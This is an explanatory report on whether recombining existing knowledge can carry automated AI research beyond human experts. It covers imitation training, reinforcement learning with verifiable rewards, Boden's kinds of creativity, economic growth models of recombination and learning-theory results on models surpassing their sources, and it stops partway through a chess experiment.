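# Can Recombining Existing Knowledge Carry Automated AI Research to Superhuman Capability?

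## The question and the ideas it rests on

In automated AI research, AI systems choose, run and interpret the work of improving AI systems. Most of the systems doing this research are large language models, which are programs that produce text and code one piece at a time. Most of their ability comes from training on things people wrote. Many of their discoveries so far look like recombination, which means making a new idea by joining existing ideas or techniques. Researchers disagree about how far recombination can go. Some expect that, at machine speed, it will carry AI research past the best human experts. Others think a system trained on human work will not get far beyond the people who did that work.

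In the August 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the question behind this dispute to the head of the AI company Anthropic. He asked why models that had memorised more or less all human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel reasoned that a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice two causes of the same symptom and spot a cure. Amodei agreed that there had been no big discoveries and attributed this partly to the models' limited skill, which he expected to improve as they got larger. He admitted he had no real answer to why so much knowledge was not already an advantage. He guessed that models were "on the cusp", above all in biology, where a discovery depends more on knowing many facts than on finding a formula. Eighteen months later, *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025), a post on the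 economics blog Marginal Revolution, reported that Patel had still heard no good answer.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now writes that models make discoveries by connecting ideas across fields, at least in mathematics, where a computer can check the result. He expects the same to happen in AI research.

### How the models learn

Imitation training means adjusting a model until it predicts human-made text or actions. In the 2023 interview, Amodei gave the example of a sentence that begins "two plus two equals", where the model has to get to "four" to predict the next word. The training procedure gives the model a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word the human writer used. A model that gave "four" a probability of 0.9 gets a penalty of about 0.1, and one that gave it 0.1 gets about 2.3. Training adjusts the model's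 internal numbers to reduce the total penalty over an enormous quantity of text. The formula doesn't take into account whether the text is true, so if the writer had written "five", the same procedure would push the model towards "five".

A base model is a language model that has been through imitation training but not reinforcement learning. Given the question "What is the capital of Peru?", it may continue with "Lima" or with another question, such as "What is the capital of Chile?", because the human writing it imitates includes quizzes.

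A verifier is anything that checks a candidate result, such as a proof checker, a test suite or an experiment. For example, a short script can check a sorting program by running it on a hundred shuffled lists and confirming that each comes back in order.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, trains a model by rewarding it when a verifier accepts its answer. Suppose the problem is 17 × 24. The model writes eight attempts, the verifier accepts the ones that end in 408, and training makes the steps in those attempts more likely next time. The model doesn't need a human solution to imitate. But a reward can only strengthen something the model already does occasionally. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is one in a thousand, a thousand attempts have about a 63% chance of producing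 a success. When *p* is one in a billion, that chance is about one in a million, so in practice the model has nothing to learn from. What a model can learn through RLVR therefore depends on which problems the base model can sometimes solve by luck, and on whether easier problems can serve as steps towards harder ones.

### Three kinds of creativity

The usual vocabulary for kinds of new idea comes from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden (2004) defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas that are new, surprising and valuable, and distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. Research needs the second kind. It is hard to tell which kind a language model has produced, because an idea that looks new may already be in its training text.

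Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, illustrates her three kinds of creativity with examples from the history of science. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas that were previously linked only indirectly, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity works within an accepted style of thinking, such as a theory of molecules, and finds out what its rules allow. Transformational creativity alters or drops one of those rules. Friedrich von Kekulé's proposal that benzene is a ring meant dropping the rule that organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms. Chemists then returned to exploratory creativity, spending years working through the compounds this change made possible. Boden thinks nearly all professional science is exploratory, including most of Crick and Watson's work.

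She also concedes that the line between exploring and transforming is blurred. Even a trivial change of rule permits structures that were impossible before, so somebody has to judge whether the change was superficial. Computer scientists use the scheme anyway. The survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) sorts methods by the kind of creativity expected of them. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) recasts the three kinds as search operations: changing where the structure of a solution comes from, changing the candidate while keeping the rules, and changing the rules that decide which solutions are allowed.

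In 2009, Boden thought combination was the hardest of the three kinds of creativity for a computer, which seems strange today. A computer could easily pair stored ideas forever, but the machines of the time lacked the rich knowledge of the world needed to produce and prune combinations so that most were interesting. Language models have since acquired something like that knowledge, and Patel's question had force because the discoveries had not followed. The models still lacked a way to prune combinations, which is what a verifier provides.

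### Why the parts need fixing in advance

In this report, a part is an existing idea or technique that goes into a combination, and conceptual invention means producing a concept, question or representation that no combination of the listed parts gives. What counts as invention therefore depends on which parts are listed. If the parts are letters of the alphabet, every published theory is a recombination, while hardly anything is if the parts are whole theories. People who say that all ideas are combinations of older ones usually choose the parts after seeing the idea. Their claim can then fit any discovery, so it cannot be used to predict what a machine will find.

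Whether a discovery counts as a recombination depends on which ideas are counted as existing knowledge, as Max Planck's work of 1900 shows. Classical physics implied that a hot body should radiate infinite energy at high frequencies. Planck avoided this result by assuming that energy is exchanged only in fixed amounts, *E* = *hν*, where *ν* is the frequency and *h* a constant. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) describes this as an assumption with no place in classical mechanics, and relative to the principles of classical physics it was a conceptual invention. But if existing knowledge includes the idea of things that come in whole units, which is familiar from handling coins, Planck's step becomes a combination of discreteness with energy. Kekulé's ring likewise becomes a combination if existing knowledge includes closed curves from geometry.

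Claims about what language models lack run into this difficulty. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that they have mastered induction (finding statistical patterns) and are fast gaining deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction (generating new explanatory hypotheses). His test case is Einstein's general relativity. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that uses a cutoff date to fix which ideas a system can recombine. He would train it only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Success would be a formidable result, but it is less clear that it would count as conceptual invention, because special relativity and the mathematics of curved spaces were both in print by 1911.

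A much smaller experiment, reported in *Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026), controls the list better. The researchers tested whether a model could work out zero. They used models no larger than the 2019 system GPT-2, which has 124 million adjustable numbers in the version they copied, and trained them on 10,000 sums such as 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10. They held back every problem with zero as a term or as the answer, so the symbol 0 appeared in training only as the last digit of numbers like 10. They had first given some of the models imitation training on English text, and for one of these they had filtered out arithmetic.

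None of the models solved the problems involving zero. Holding back other digits in a similar way caused no such trouble, so the failure had something to do with zero itself. The models improved a great deal after tens or hundreds of examples containing zero, and prior training on English roughly halved the number they needed. They could learn the concept from examples but did not derive it from the other digits. It is unclear how far this result applies to models thousands of times larger, and the test is hard to repeat on them because zero appears throughout their training data.

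*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) bases its mathematics tests on Boden's scheme and has the same problem of scale. For exploration, a model trains on counting rectangles in an octagon and is then tested on a twelve-sided figure. For combination, it learns to find common factors of whole numbers and, separately, the roots of polynomials, and is then tested on finding a common factor of two polynomials. For transformation, it learns to count words by working through cases, and is then tested on a problem that is quicker to solve by overcounting and subtracting the excess. The 2025 models trained this way improved clearly on exploration, a little on combination and hardly at all on transformation. But subtracting an overcount is a textbook method, which those models had very likely seen in imitation training. "Transformative" here means new relative to the practice problems, which is a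 much weaker standard than new relative to everything the model has read.

### The ceiling argument

The best-known advocate of an imitation ceiling, a limit on a system's ability set by the people whose work it was trained on, is David Silver, a key developer of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Fortune (2026) quotes him as calling language models powerful but constrained by human knowledge. With Richard Sutton, another leading figure in reinforcement learning, he has also written that in mathematics, coding and science the knowledge extracted from human data "is rapidly approaching a limit", as Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, reports. Spelled out for automated AI research, the argument runs:

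1. A base model's knowledge and methods come from human-made text and actions.
2. A model trained to predict what people produce can at best match the people who produced it.
3. RLVR selects among things the base model can already do and adds nothing of a different kind.
4. Research better than that of the best human experts needs ideas or methods those experts do not have.
5. So models trained in this way will not do better research than the best human experts.

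Silver rejects the argument's premise about RLVR, or at least any version of it that covers reinforcement learning in general, because he holds that learning by trial and error is the way to get beyond human knowledge. People who apply the ceiling to current models need that premise, because these models no longer learn by imitation alone.

The premise about matching the people who produced the text is also ambiguous, because it could mean the best single author or all the authors together. No chemist has read all of economics, and a model trained on both fields may combine them in a way that neither chemists nor economists would. If the limit is the pooled knowledge of everyone who ever published, it may be far above what any living expert knows, and then the conclusion does not follow.

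There is also a philosophical argument for a ceiling, which predates language models. Zeng and colleagues trace it to Jerry Fodor, who argued that nobody can learn a system of concepts more powerful than the one they have, because they would have to frame it as a hypothesis and their present concepts cannot express it. This proves too much as a case against AI, because it applies equally to people, and people did arrive at zero as a number, even if it took them more than two thousand years from the first Babylonian placeholder. The psychologist Susan Carey answers Fodor by proposing that learners first adopt a symbol as a kind of blank, then fill in its meaning through use. If she is right about children, Fodor's argument does not rule out machines doing the same, though whether they can is an open question.

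### The compounding argument

The opposing case has its clearest statement in *LLM Daydreaming*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern that sets out to answer Patel. Ordinary chatbots, Gwern observes, do not learn from their own thinking and do no thinking between requests. He proposes a background loop. It draws two concepts at random from memory, one model looks for a non-obvious link between them, and another model acts as critic and throws out the dull ones. Whatever survives goes back into memory, where later draws can pick it up. As premises:

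1. A language model holds parts from more fields than any one person can master.
2. Some combinations of those parts are valuable and nobody has tried them.
3. Checking a candidate is easier than producing a good one, so a system can generate many and keep the few that pass.
4. Each result it keeps becomes a new part, open to further combination.
5. So discoveries feed further discoveries, and the process can run past what human experts reach.

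The conclusion depends on a number that the premises do not supply, the share of combinations worth keeping. Take 1,000 parts, which make 499,500 pairs. If one pair in 100,000 is worth keeping, a full search yields about five new parts. Those five create 5,010 new pairs, which at the same rate yield an average of only 0.05 new parts, and the process dies out. If one pair in 1,000 is worth keeping, the search yields about 500 new parts, which create some 625,000 new pairs, and the next round yields more than the last. Roughly, with *n* parts and a hit rate of *h*, the product *n* × *h* has to reach one before results replace themselves. Whether progress compounds, in the sense that each result eases the next by enough to keep the pace from falling, depends on that product. It also depends on how *h* changes, since searchers tend to take the easy combinations first.

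The other weak point is cost, as Gwern acknowledges. Nearly all combinations are useless, and he guesses that the search might cost up to twenty times as much as ordinary use of a model. The critic in his proposal is a language model that scores ideas for novelty, coherence and usefulness. This is a far weaker check than a proof checker, and a loop that builds on the results it accepts will also build on its mistakes.

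### Three questions that people run together

The easiest question to settle is whether combining existing knowledge can yield new results at all. One result is enough if a verifier accepts it and a careful search does not find it in earlier work. AI proofs of famous open problems are obvious candidates. Other evidence comes from records of past science, which show how much human discovery was recombination, and from training experiments in which researchers control the parts being combined. None of this evidence shows how often attempts succeed, and a success on the tenth attempt means something different from a success on the ten-millionth.

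Superhuman research capability means producing better research than the best experts given the same resources, so the direct evidence is a contest in which both sides get the same problem and the same resources. Learning theory can show that a system trained by imitation is not necessarily limited to the level of those it imitates, but this does not show that a particular system has surpassed them. Success in mathematics also may not transfer to AI research, because a computer can often check a proof quickly, whereas checking an idea about how to train a large model can mean training one. When ideas take more resources to test than to generate, progress is limited by an evaluation bottleneck, and better ideas help only to the extent that they improve the choice of what to test.

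Whether the gains compound is the hardest question to answer because it concerns change over time. Researchers can use growth models to work out the conditions under which gains would compound. Testing whether those conditions hold requires measuring the pace of research over several years and separating the effect of earlier results from that of more computing power and money. A short record can mislead because a machine first working through any large stock of untried combinations will produce a burst of discoveries, whether or not those discoveries replenish the stock. For the first year or two, the two cases could look identical.

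## Economic models of growth by recombination

A search sustains itself when the number of parts times the hit rate reaches one, but this condition leaves out the resources needed to find out which combinations are good. Economists who model growth by recombination include these resources, and most of their disagreements come from different assumptions about them.

Joseph Schumpeter had described innovation as new combinations by 1934. Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) turned the idea into a mathematical model. His analogy was an agricultural research station, which crosses existing plant varieties to breed better ones and can then cross the offspring too.

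### Weitzman's model

Each of *A* ideas can pair with *A* − 1 others, which gives *A*(*A* − 1)/2 distinct pairs. A hundred ideas form 4,950 pairs, and 1,000 ideas form 499,500, about a hundred times as many. The 101st idea adds 100 new pairs, and the 1,001st adds 1,000. If a fixed share of new pairs became useful ideas without any research effort, growth would keep speeding up.

Weitzman makes research cost something. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, write out his mechanism in equations. In a given year, society divides a research budget *J* equally among *H* new pairs. A pair that receives *x* = *J*/*H* becomes a useful idea with probability *p*(*x*). This probability is zero without spending, and each extra unit of spending adds no more to it than the unit before. The expected number of new ideas is

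*H* × *p*(*J*/*H*).

Suppose that a pair given *x* units of the budget succeeds with probability *p*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*x*/10), and that the budget is 100 units. With 10 pairs, each gets 10 units and has a 63% chance of success, so about 6.3 succeed. With 100 pairs, each gets one unit and about 9.5 succeed. With 1,000 pairs, about 9.95 succeed, and with a million, just under 10. Extra pairs therefore hardly help after the first hundred. Doubling the budget with 1,000 pairs raises the number of successes to 19.8.

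In general, as the number of candidates grows, the number of new ideas approaches *J* × *p*′(0), where *p*′(0) is the chance of success from the first unit of spending. The cost of a new idea levels off at 1/*p*′(0), which is 10 units in the example, and no longer depends on *H*. This is the evaluation bottleneck in its simplest mathematical form. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by our ability to generate new ideas than by our ability to process them into usable form.

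Growth continues in his model because the research budget grows too. Society spends a constant share of its output on research, and ideas make workers more productive. As long as investment in machines and buildings keeps pace, output rises in proportion to *A*. The number of new ideas per year is then also proportional to *A*, which makes growth exponential. The long-run growth rate depends on how much society invests and how much it costs to process an idea. Doubling the number of untried pairs does not change it. If capital earns a third of all income, a common textbook figure, halving the processing cost makes long-run growth about 1.6 times as fast.

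Tsur and Zemel extend Weitzman's model by letting society choose how much to spend on research. They find that growth lasts only if the long-run return on investment exceeds the rate at which people discount the future. Making combinations cheaper to test raises that return, so it could allow an otherwise stagnant economy to grow. The economy also needs enough initial capital. Below a threshold, research either never pays or pays for a while and then stops abruptly, and knowledge stops growing even if many combinations remain untried. Economies that do keep growing end up spending a constant share on research, as Weitzman had assumed.

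These results require the cost per idea to level off. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) instead lets the costs of generating and validating ideas rise as ideas multiply, and the growth of knowledge can then stall or even turn negative. A milder rise is enough to stop progress from compounding. If the cost of an idea rises in proportion to *A*, a budget that also grows in proportion to *A* buys the same number of ideas every year, and the percentage growth rate falls towards zero. Costs in AI research could rise like this if researchers have to test each generation of ideas on larger and more expensive models.

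### Jones's recipes

Jones (2021), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, is disappointed that the number of combinations matters so little in Weitzman's result. In his model, each combination is a recipe whose value is drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and only the best recipe found so far counts. Most recipes are bad, and Jones repeats a seminar remark, credited to the economist George Akerlof, that most combinations are "like chicken ice cream".

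How fast the best of *K* independent draws improves as *K* grows depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly very high values become rare. After *K* draws, the chance that the next one sets a record is about 1/*K* whatever the distribution, because every draw is equally likely to be the best, but the tail determines how much better the new record is.

In an exponential distribution with mean 1, which has a thin tail, the chance of a value above *x* is e^(−*x*). The best of *K* draws averages about ln *K* + 0.58, so each thousandfold increase in draws adds about 6.9. The average best is 7.5 for 1,000 draws, 14.4 for 1,000,000 and 21.3 for a billion. In a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, which has a fat tail, the chance of a value above *x* is 1/*x*², and the average best draw grows with the square root of *K*. Each thousandfold increase in draws multiplies it by about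 32, so it rises from 56 for 1,000 draws to about 1,770 for 1,000,000.

Jones builds on a 1997 result by Samuel Kortum. If the values drawn have a Pareto tail and the number of draws grows by a constant percentage each year, the best draw also grows by a constant percentage. With an exponential tail, the same growth in draws adds only a fixed amount to the best draw each year, so its growth rate falls.

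Jones restores exponential growth by letting the number of draws grow combinatorially. If each of *N* ingredients can be either in or out of a recipe, there are 2^*N* recipes. Since ln(2^*N*) is about 0.69 × *N*, the value of the best recipe is roughly proportional to the number of ingredients. Ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes, and the best of them averages 7.5. Twenty make about a million, and the best averages 14.4. Forty make about 1.1 trillion, and the best averages 28.3. If the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, the value of the best recipe also grows by about 2% a year.

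This doesn't work for every distribution. In the table, *K* is the number of draws, and the last column assumes that *K* = 2^*N* and that *N* grows at a constant rate *g*.

| Distribution of values | The best of *K* draws rises like | Growth of the best recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto with exponent *b* | *K*^(1/*b*) | explosive |
| Lognormal | e^√(ln *K*) | the growth rate keeps rising |
| Exponential | ln *K* | steady, at *g* |
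| Normal | √(ln *K*) | steady, at *g*/2 |
| Gompertz (used to model human lifespans) | ln(ln *K*) | the growth rate fades to zero |

In Jones's model, *N* grows as *R* researchers evaluate new ingredients, at a rate proportional to *R*^λ × *N*^φ. A λ below 1 means that researchers partly duplicate each other's work. Past work makes later evaluation easier if φ is positive and harder if φ is negative. Jones assumes that φ is below 1, so a constant number of researchers cannot keep *N* growing exponentially. In the simplest case, with λ = 1 and φ = 0, a constant number of researchers adds the same number of ingredients every year, and the best recipe improves by equal steps. Exponential growth comes from exponential growth in the number of researchers, which Jones attributes to population growth. Whether AI systems could supply that growth by improving AI is a separate question.

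### The cost of discarding bad combinations

Weitzman's model requires resources for every combination, whereas Jones's in effect requires them only for ingredients. Going from 100 ingredients to 101 doubles the number of recipes, adding more than 10^30. A machine that checked a billion recipes a second would need about 40 trillion years to check the added ones.

Jones raises this objection himself and has two replies. Patent and publication counts have grown roughly exponentially, as his model predicts and Kortum's does not. He also suggests that only good ideas take long to evaluate. Chess grandmasters dismiss most moves at a glance and often find the move chosen by computers that search billions of moves a second. The number of record-breaking recipes also stays manageable, because doubling the number of recipes produces about 0.7 new records on average, whether there were a thousand recipes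 before or a trillion.

The chess comparison conflicts with Jones's assumption that the values of different recipes are independent. Under that assumption, testing one recipe reveals nothing about any other, so nobody could rule out a whole family of recipes at once. And 10^30 recipes are too many to check one by one, even briefly. A grandmaster can skip most moves because similar positions tend to have similar values. Recipes that share ingredients probably have related values too, but then there are fewer independent draws than 2^*N*. Jones leaves correlated values to future work and expects his result to hold if the correlation decays quickly.

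The kind of mistake a quick filter makes also matters, because in this model random errors lower the best surviving value much less than a consistent prejudice does. If a language model acts as the critic, as in Gwern's proposal, and wrongly throws out half of all good recipes at random, an exponential tail means the best surviving value falls by only about 0.7, the equivalent of losing one ingredient. If the critic instead rejects every recipe that contains an unfamiliar ingredient, and half the ingredients are unfamiliar, the best surviving value falls by about half.

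If testing each combination costs money, as Weitzman assumes, and the values of combinations have a thin tail, as Jones assumes, growth is slower than in either model. An exponentially growing research budget then pays for an exponentially growing number of tests, but the best result improves by only a constant amount per period.

### AI as an aid to search

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, were among the first to put AI into a model of this kind. Their examples were systems that predict which molecules might make good drugs or what a change in DNA does to a cell. Out of the world's *A* ideas, a single researcher can reach *A*^φ, where φ is between 0 and 1. With φ = 0.5, a researcher reaches 100 ideas out of 10,000, or 1%, but only 1,000 out of a million, or 0.1%. The ideas within reach can form *Z* = 2^(*A*^φ) combinations. The number of new ideas per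 year is

β × *L*^λ × (*Z*^θ − 1)/θ.

The parameters are:

- *L*, the number of researchers;
- λ, between 0 and 1, which is lower when researchers duplicate each other's discoveries more;
- β, the general productivity of discovery;
- φ, access to existing knowledge, which search engines and similar tools raise;
- θ, between 0 and 1, which measures how well researchers can find the useful combinations in a huge and complicated space.

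When θ reaches zero, the formula becomes β × ln 2 × *L*^λ × *A*^φ, which is standard in growth theory. Agrawal and colleagues compare this case to purely local search, in which a researcher starts from something that works and varies one element at a time. The number of combinations searched then rises only in proportion to what the researcher knows. When θ is positive, researchers search a larger part of the space, and Agrawal and colleagues expect AI to raise θ.

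If φ = 0.5 and β × *L*^λ = 1, a researcher reaches 10 of 100 existing ideas, which form 1,024 combinations. The yearly output is then 6.9 new ideas (6.9% growth) when θ = 0 and 10 new ideas (10% growth) when θ = 0.1. With 10,000 existing ideas and the same number of researchers, growth falls to 0.7% when θ = 0 but rises to about 102% when θ = 0.1.

If θ falls to zero as knowledge accumulates, growth therefore settles at a steady long-run rate of λ*n*/(1 − φ), where *n* is the growth rate of the population and so of the number of researchers. With λ = 1 and *n* = 1%, this gives 2% a year when φ = 0.5 and 4% when φ = 0.75. Better access to knowledge raises growth permanently, whereas a higher β or a temporary rise in θ raises it only for a while. If θ instead settles at any positive value, growth eventually accelerates without limit.

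That acceleration can take a long time to begin. With φ = 0.5, θ = 0.01 and a constant number of researchers, the growth rate falls until there are about 53,000 ideas, then starts to rise. Slowing progress is therefore compatible with either outcome.

Agrawal and colleagues assume that θ falls to zero because they think complexity eventually overwhelms any search technology. They also say that the steady case appeals to them because unbounded growth would break any reasonable growth model. In a later chapter in *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) call it "trivial to produce explosive growth rates" in models of combinatorial search and restrict themselves to steady growth as a discipline. The choice is sensible for economists studying a whole economy, but it means that neither their model nor an explosive version of it is evidence about whether an explosion would occur.

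The assumption that φ is below 1 fits people, who can read only a limited amount. A language model trained on most of what people have published might come close to φ = 1. If φ = 1 and θ = 0, the formula gives exponential growth even with a constant number of researchers. But a model may not be able to use everything it has read, which was the point of Patel's question to Amodei.

The 2018 model also covers teams. Two researchers who each know 10 different ideas have 1,024 combinations apiece, but more than a million if they pool their knowledge. When θ = 0, pooling makes no difference to the number of discoveries. When θ = 0.1, the pair makes 30 discoveries together for every 20 they would make separately. Three more parameters describe how teams work:

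- η is the chance that a team's organiser has a working relationship with any given researcher, and a higher η means larger teams;
- γ is 1 if team members know entirely different things and 0 if they all know the same things;
- ψ is 0 if no two teams make the same discovery and 1 if all of them do.

One language model with the knowledge of many specialists resembles a large team that doesn't first have to be brought together. A thousand copies of that model are closer to the case of γ = 0, in which a team has no more knowledge to combine than a single member does.

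In the 2026 chapter, Agrawal and colleagues split research into generating questions, generating ideas, designing candidates and testing them. They multiply the productivities of the four stages, so in their formula a tenfold gain at one stage raises the total tenfold if the others stay the same. By contrast, in Weitzman's model extra ideas add almost nothing once testing is the constraint.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a real example of a large gain at one stage of research that has spread to the next stage but not yet to the one after. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that the rate at which scientists determine protein structures by experiment has hardly changed since AlphaFold's release. Basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15 to 40% relative to proteins that already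 had one. They found no evidence so far of more early-stage drug development aimed at those proteins.

### Near and distant combinations

AI may also change which combinations researchers try. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models ideas as a network in which distance measures how different two ideas are. Each firm chooses how distant the ideas it combines will be. Distant combinations fail more often but bring larger advances when they work. A successful firm earns monopoly profits until another firm's innovation displaces it. Economists call this displacement creative destruction, and they call models built around it Schumpeterian.

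In an earlier version of the paper, an attempt at distance *d* succeeded with probability e^(−*bd*/*P*), where *P* is the power of AI in research and *b* sets how quickly that probability falls with distance. A success was worth *d*^η, with η between 0 and 1 (a different η from the one for teams). The expected value of an attempt is highest at *d* = η*P*/*b*, so doubling *P* doubles the distance firms aim for. But the three economists assumed that *P* first rises and then falls as AI takes over a larger share of research tasks. They expected the fall because heavy reliance on AI would draw researchers to the same well-explored topics, increasing duplication and reducing originality. They also set *P* to zero when humans did none of the work, and concluded that under full automation firms would stop combining distant ideas and knowledge would stop growing. That conclusion follows directly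 from the assumption about *P*, so it is not evidence about what a fully automated laboratory would achieve.

The October 2026 revision no longer lists this collapse among its main results, and it gives a different reason for the turn towards nearby ideas. In the revised model, AI makes combinations easier at every distance, and proportionally more so at long ones. But it also helps competitors, so innovations arrive faster, each monopoly is shorter, and a risky attempt at a distant combination earns less. Under specific conditions, firms first try more distant combinations as the share of automated tasks rises, then return to nearer ones past a threshold. Growth can still keep rising because the smaller advances come more often, but it can slow if the distance shrinks fast enough.

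This mechanism depends on the profits of rival firms. An AI laboratory that uses its discoveries to improve its own systems has other reasons to attempt difficult work, so the threshold may not apply to automated AI research. The order is reversed in models by the economist Joshua Gans, which Bazzichi and colleagues discuss. Weak AI favours incremental work because it makes familiar topics easier to study, and only sufficiently capable AI leads scientists towards novel questions.

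The evidence is also mixed on whether AI narrows the range of subjects scientists study. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study by Hao and others in which scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6%. Hill and Stein's result for proteins instead suggests a shift towards less-studied subjects.

### Where the parts come from

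In Weitzman's model, successful combinations become new parts. In the 2018 model of Agrawal and colleagues, discoveries also join the stock *A*. In Jones's model, researchers evaluate new ingredients, but he doesn't explain how the ingredients arise. He considers letting recipes serve as ingredients, which would make the number of possible recipes grow even faster, but sets this aside because evaluation would remain the constraint. None of these models treats conceptual invention as a separate activity, and each new idea adds one to the stock, whether it is a small adjustment or the invention of calculus.

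A fixed stock of basic ideas allows only a limited number of combinations, unless the same ideas can be combined repeatedly. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) simulated growth from 10 basic ideas and found that it was exponential when such repetition was allowed. The paper then rules out repetition as unrealistic, which caps the number of possible combinations at 31 for 5 basic ideas, 1,023 for 10, 32,767 for 15 and 1,048,575 for 20. Combining two combinations then only gives another set of the original ideas, so feeding results back into the search doesn't raise the cap.

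With 100 parts, nobody would ever reach the cap. But a fixed stock of parts slows progress much sooner if the values of the combinations have a thin tail. Under an exponential distribution, raising the average best result from 10 to 20 takes about 22,000 times as many tests. A laboratory that tests at a constant speed would see its progress slow while nearly all the combinations remained untried. With a fat tail, the same search would stay productive for much longer.

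*Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) says that the mathematics of recombination is well developed but that the empirical support is limited and often inconclusive.

*Innovation through Recombination* (Teng, 2025) provides the most direct measurement, using 13,786 anti-allergic drugs from 310 firms. It treats each drug as a combination of functional groups, the clusters of atoms that largely determine how a drug behaves in the body. A standard algorithm identifies these groups, so nobody chooses them after seeing the result. Between 1990 and 2010, 79% of new drugs were recombinations of known groups, 13% contained a new group, and the rest reused a combination that the same firm had already patented. The share with a new group fell from 20% to 8% over the period. The 79% includes combinations that were new only to the firm, and it falls to 65% when only combinations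 new to the whole market are counted.

Teng also found that, after controlling for firm size, firms that had previously used 1% more functional groups produced about 0.9% more new drugs over the next five years. If output were proportional to the number of possible pairs of groups, the figure would be about 2%, and if it were proportional to the number of all possible combinations, it would be far higher. So something other than a shortage of combinations was probably limiting these firms, as Weitzman's model implies. The estimate is a correlation, though, and firms planning more drugs may have explored more groups beforehand.

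In Teng's calibrated model of the industry, removing recombination cuts growth by 80% in the short run and to zero in the long run, as new groups become harder to find. This supports the view that recombination can sustain progress, but progress did not accelerate. Firms patented roughly 650 anti-allergic drugs a year throughout the period, so recombination made up for declining novelty without raising the total. The patent count does not reflect that drugs with new groups drew more citations and a stronger stock-market response.

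Most of the other parameters have only assumed values. Tsur and Zemel leave the success probability as a general function, and Agrawal and colleagues illustrate θ and φ with examples. Jones works out what each kind of tail implies without estimating the tail. Growth rates alone cannot identify the tail, because different tails can produce the same rate. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year and each makes one draw a year from a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2, the best idea improves by 2% a year. It improves at the same rate if the distribution is normal and the number of ingredients also grows by 4% a year.

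If AI allowed a thousand times as many tests, the best result would improve about 32-fold in the Pareto case, but by about 13% in the normal case, starting from a trillion tests.

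## Learning theory on whether an imitator can surpass its sources

Growth models take the ability of researchers as given. An automated laboratory would depend on systems whose ability came from human work, and according to the ceiling argument, such systems can at best match the people they learned from. Learning theorists have proved a version of this claim, but it can fail where the proof's assumptions don't hold.

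### A proof of the ceiling

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, start with *k* experts. Given an input *x*, such as a chess position, expert *i* produces the output *y* with probability *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*). Each training example comes from an expert picked at random, so the data follow the average of the experts' probabilities:

*m*(*y*|*x*) = [*f*₁(*y*|*x*) + … + *f*ₖ(*y*|*x*)] / *k*.

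Imitation training minimises cross-entropy, which is the average of the −log *p* penalty. Suppose 60% of the experts would castle in a certain position. A model that gives castling a probability of *p* has an average penalty of −0.6 ln *p* − 0.4 ln(1 − *p*), which is lowest at *p* = 0.6. With unlimited data and no restriction on what it can represent, the model copies the experts' mixture of moves exactly.

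A reward function scores each output, and an expert's skill *R* is the average reward over a set of test inputs. A model that copies the mixture of the experts' outputs has a skill equal to the mean of theirs. If three experts find the right move in 50%, 60% and 70% of positions, the model finds it in 60%. The mean can't exceed the highest skill, so the model never beats the best expert. It matches the best expert only if all the experts are equally good, so the ceiling is lower than people usually assume.

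Zhang and colleagues use the word transcendence for the case in which the model does beat the best expert:

*R*(model) > the largest of *R*(*f*₁), …, *R*(*f*ₖ).

Both sides are averages over the whole test. A model can therefore achieve transcendence without beating the leading specialist on any single question.

The proof assumes that every expert is equally likely to have written about every input, that the test stays within the range of the training data, and that the model samples its answers in exactly the proportions it learned. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to exceed the limit, each of which drops one of these assumptions.

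### Denoising by majority vote

A setting called temperature changes how often a language model gives each possible answer. At temperature *τ*, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*τ* and rescales the results to add up to one. If an answer has a single rival and a probability of 70% at *τ* = 1, its probability rises to about 84% at *τ* = 0.5 and approaches 100% as *τ* nears zero. At low temperature, the model thus gives the answer that most of its sources would give, as if they had voted.

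Suppose three sources each get 70% of yes-or-no questions right, and their errors are independent. All three are right on 34.3% of questions and exactly two are right on 44.1%, so the majority is right on 78.4%. If the sources all fail on the same questions, the majority is still right on only 70%. If their errors are independent but each is right only 40% of the time, the majority does worse than any of them, at 35.2%.

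The idea of transcendence comes from a chess experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They trained three 50-million-parameter models on games from the website Lichess, one using only players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and the third up to 1500. The training data included the written moves and the result of each game, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty.

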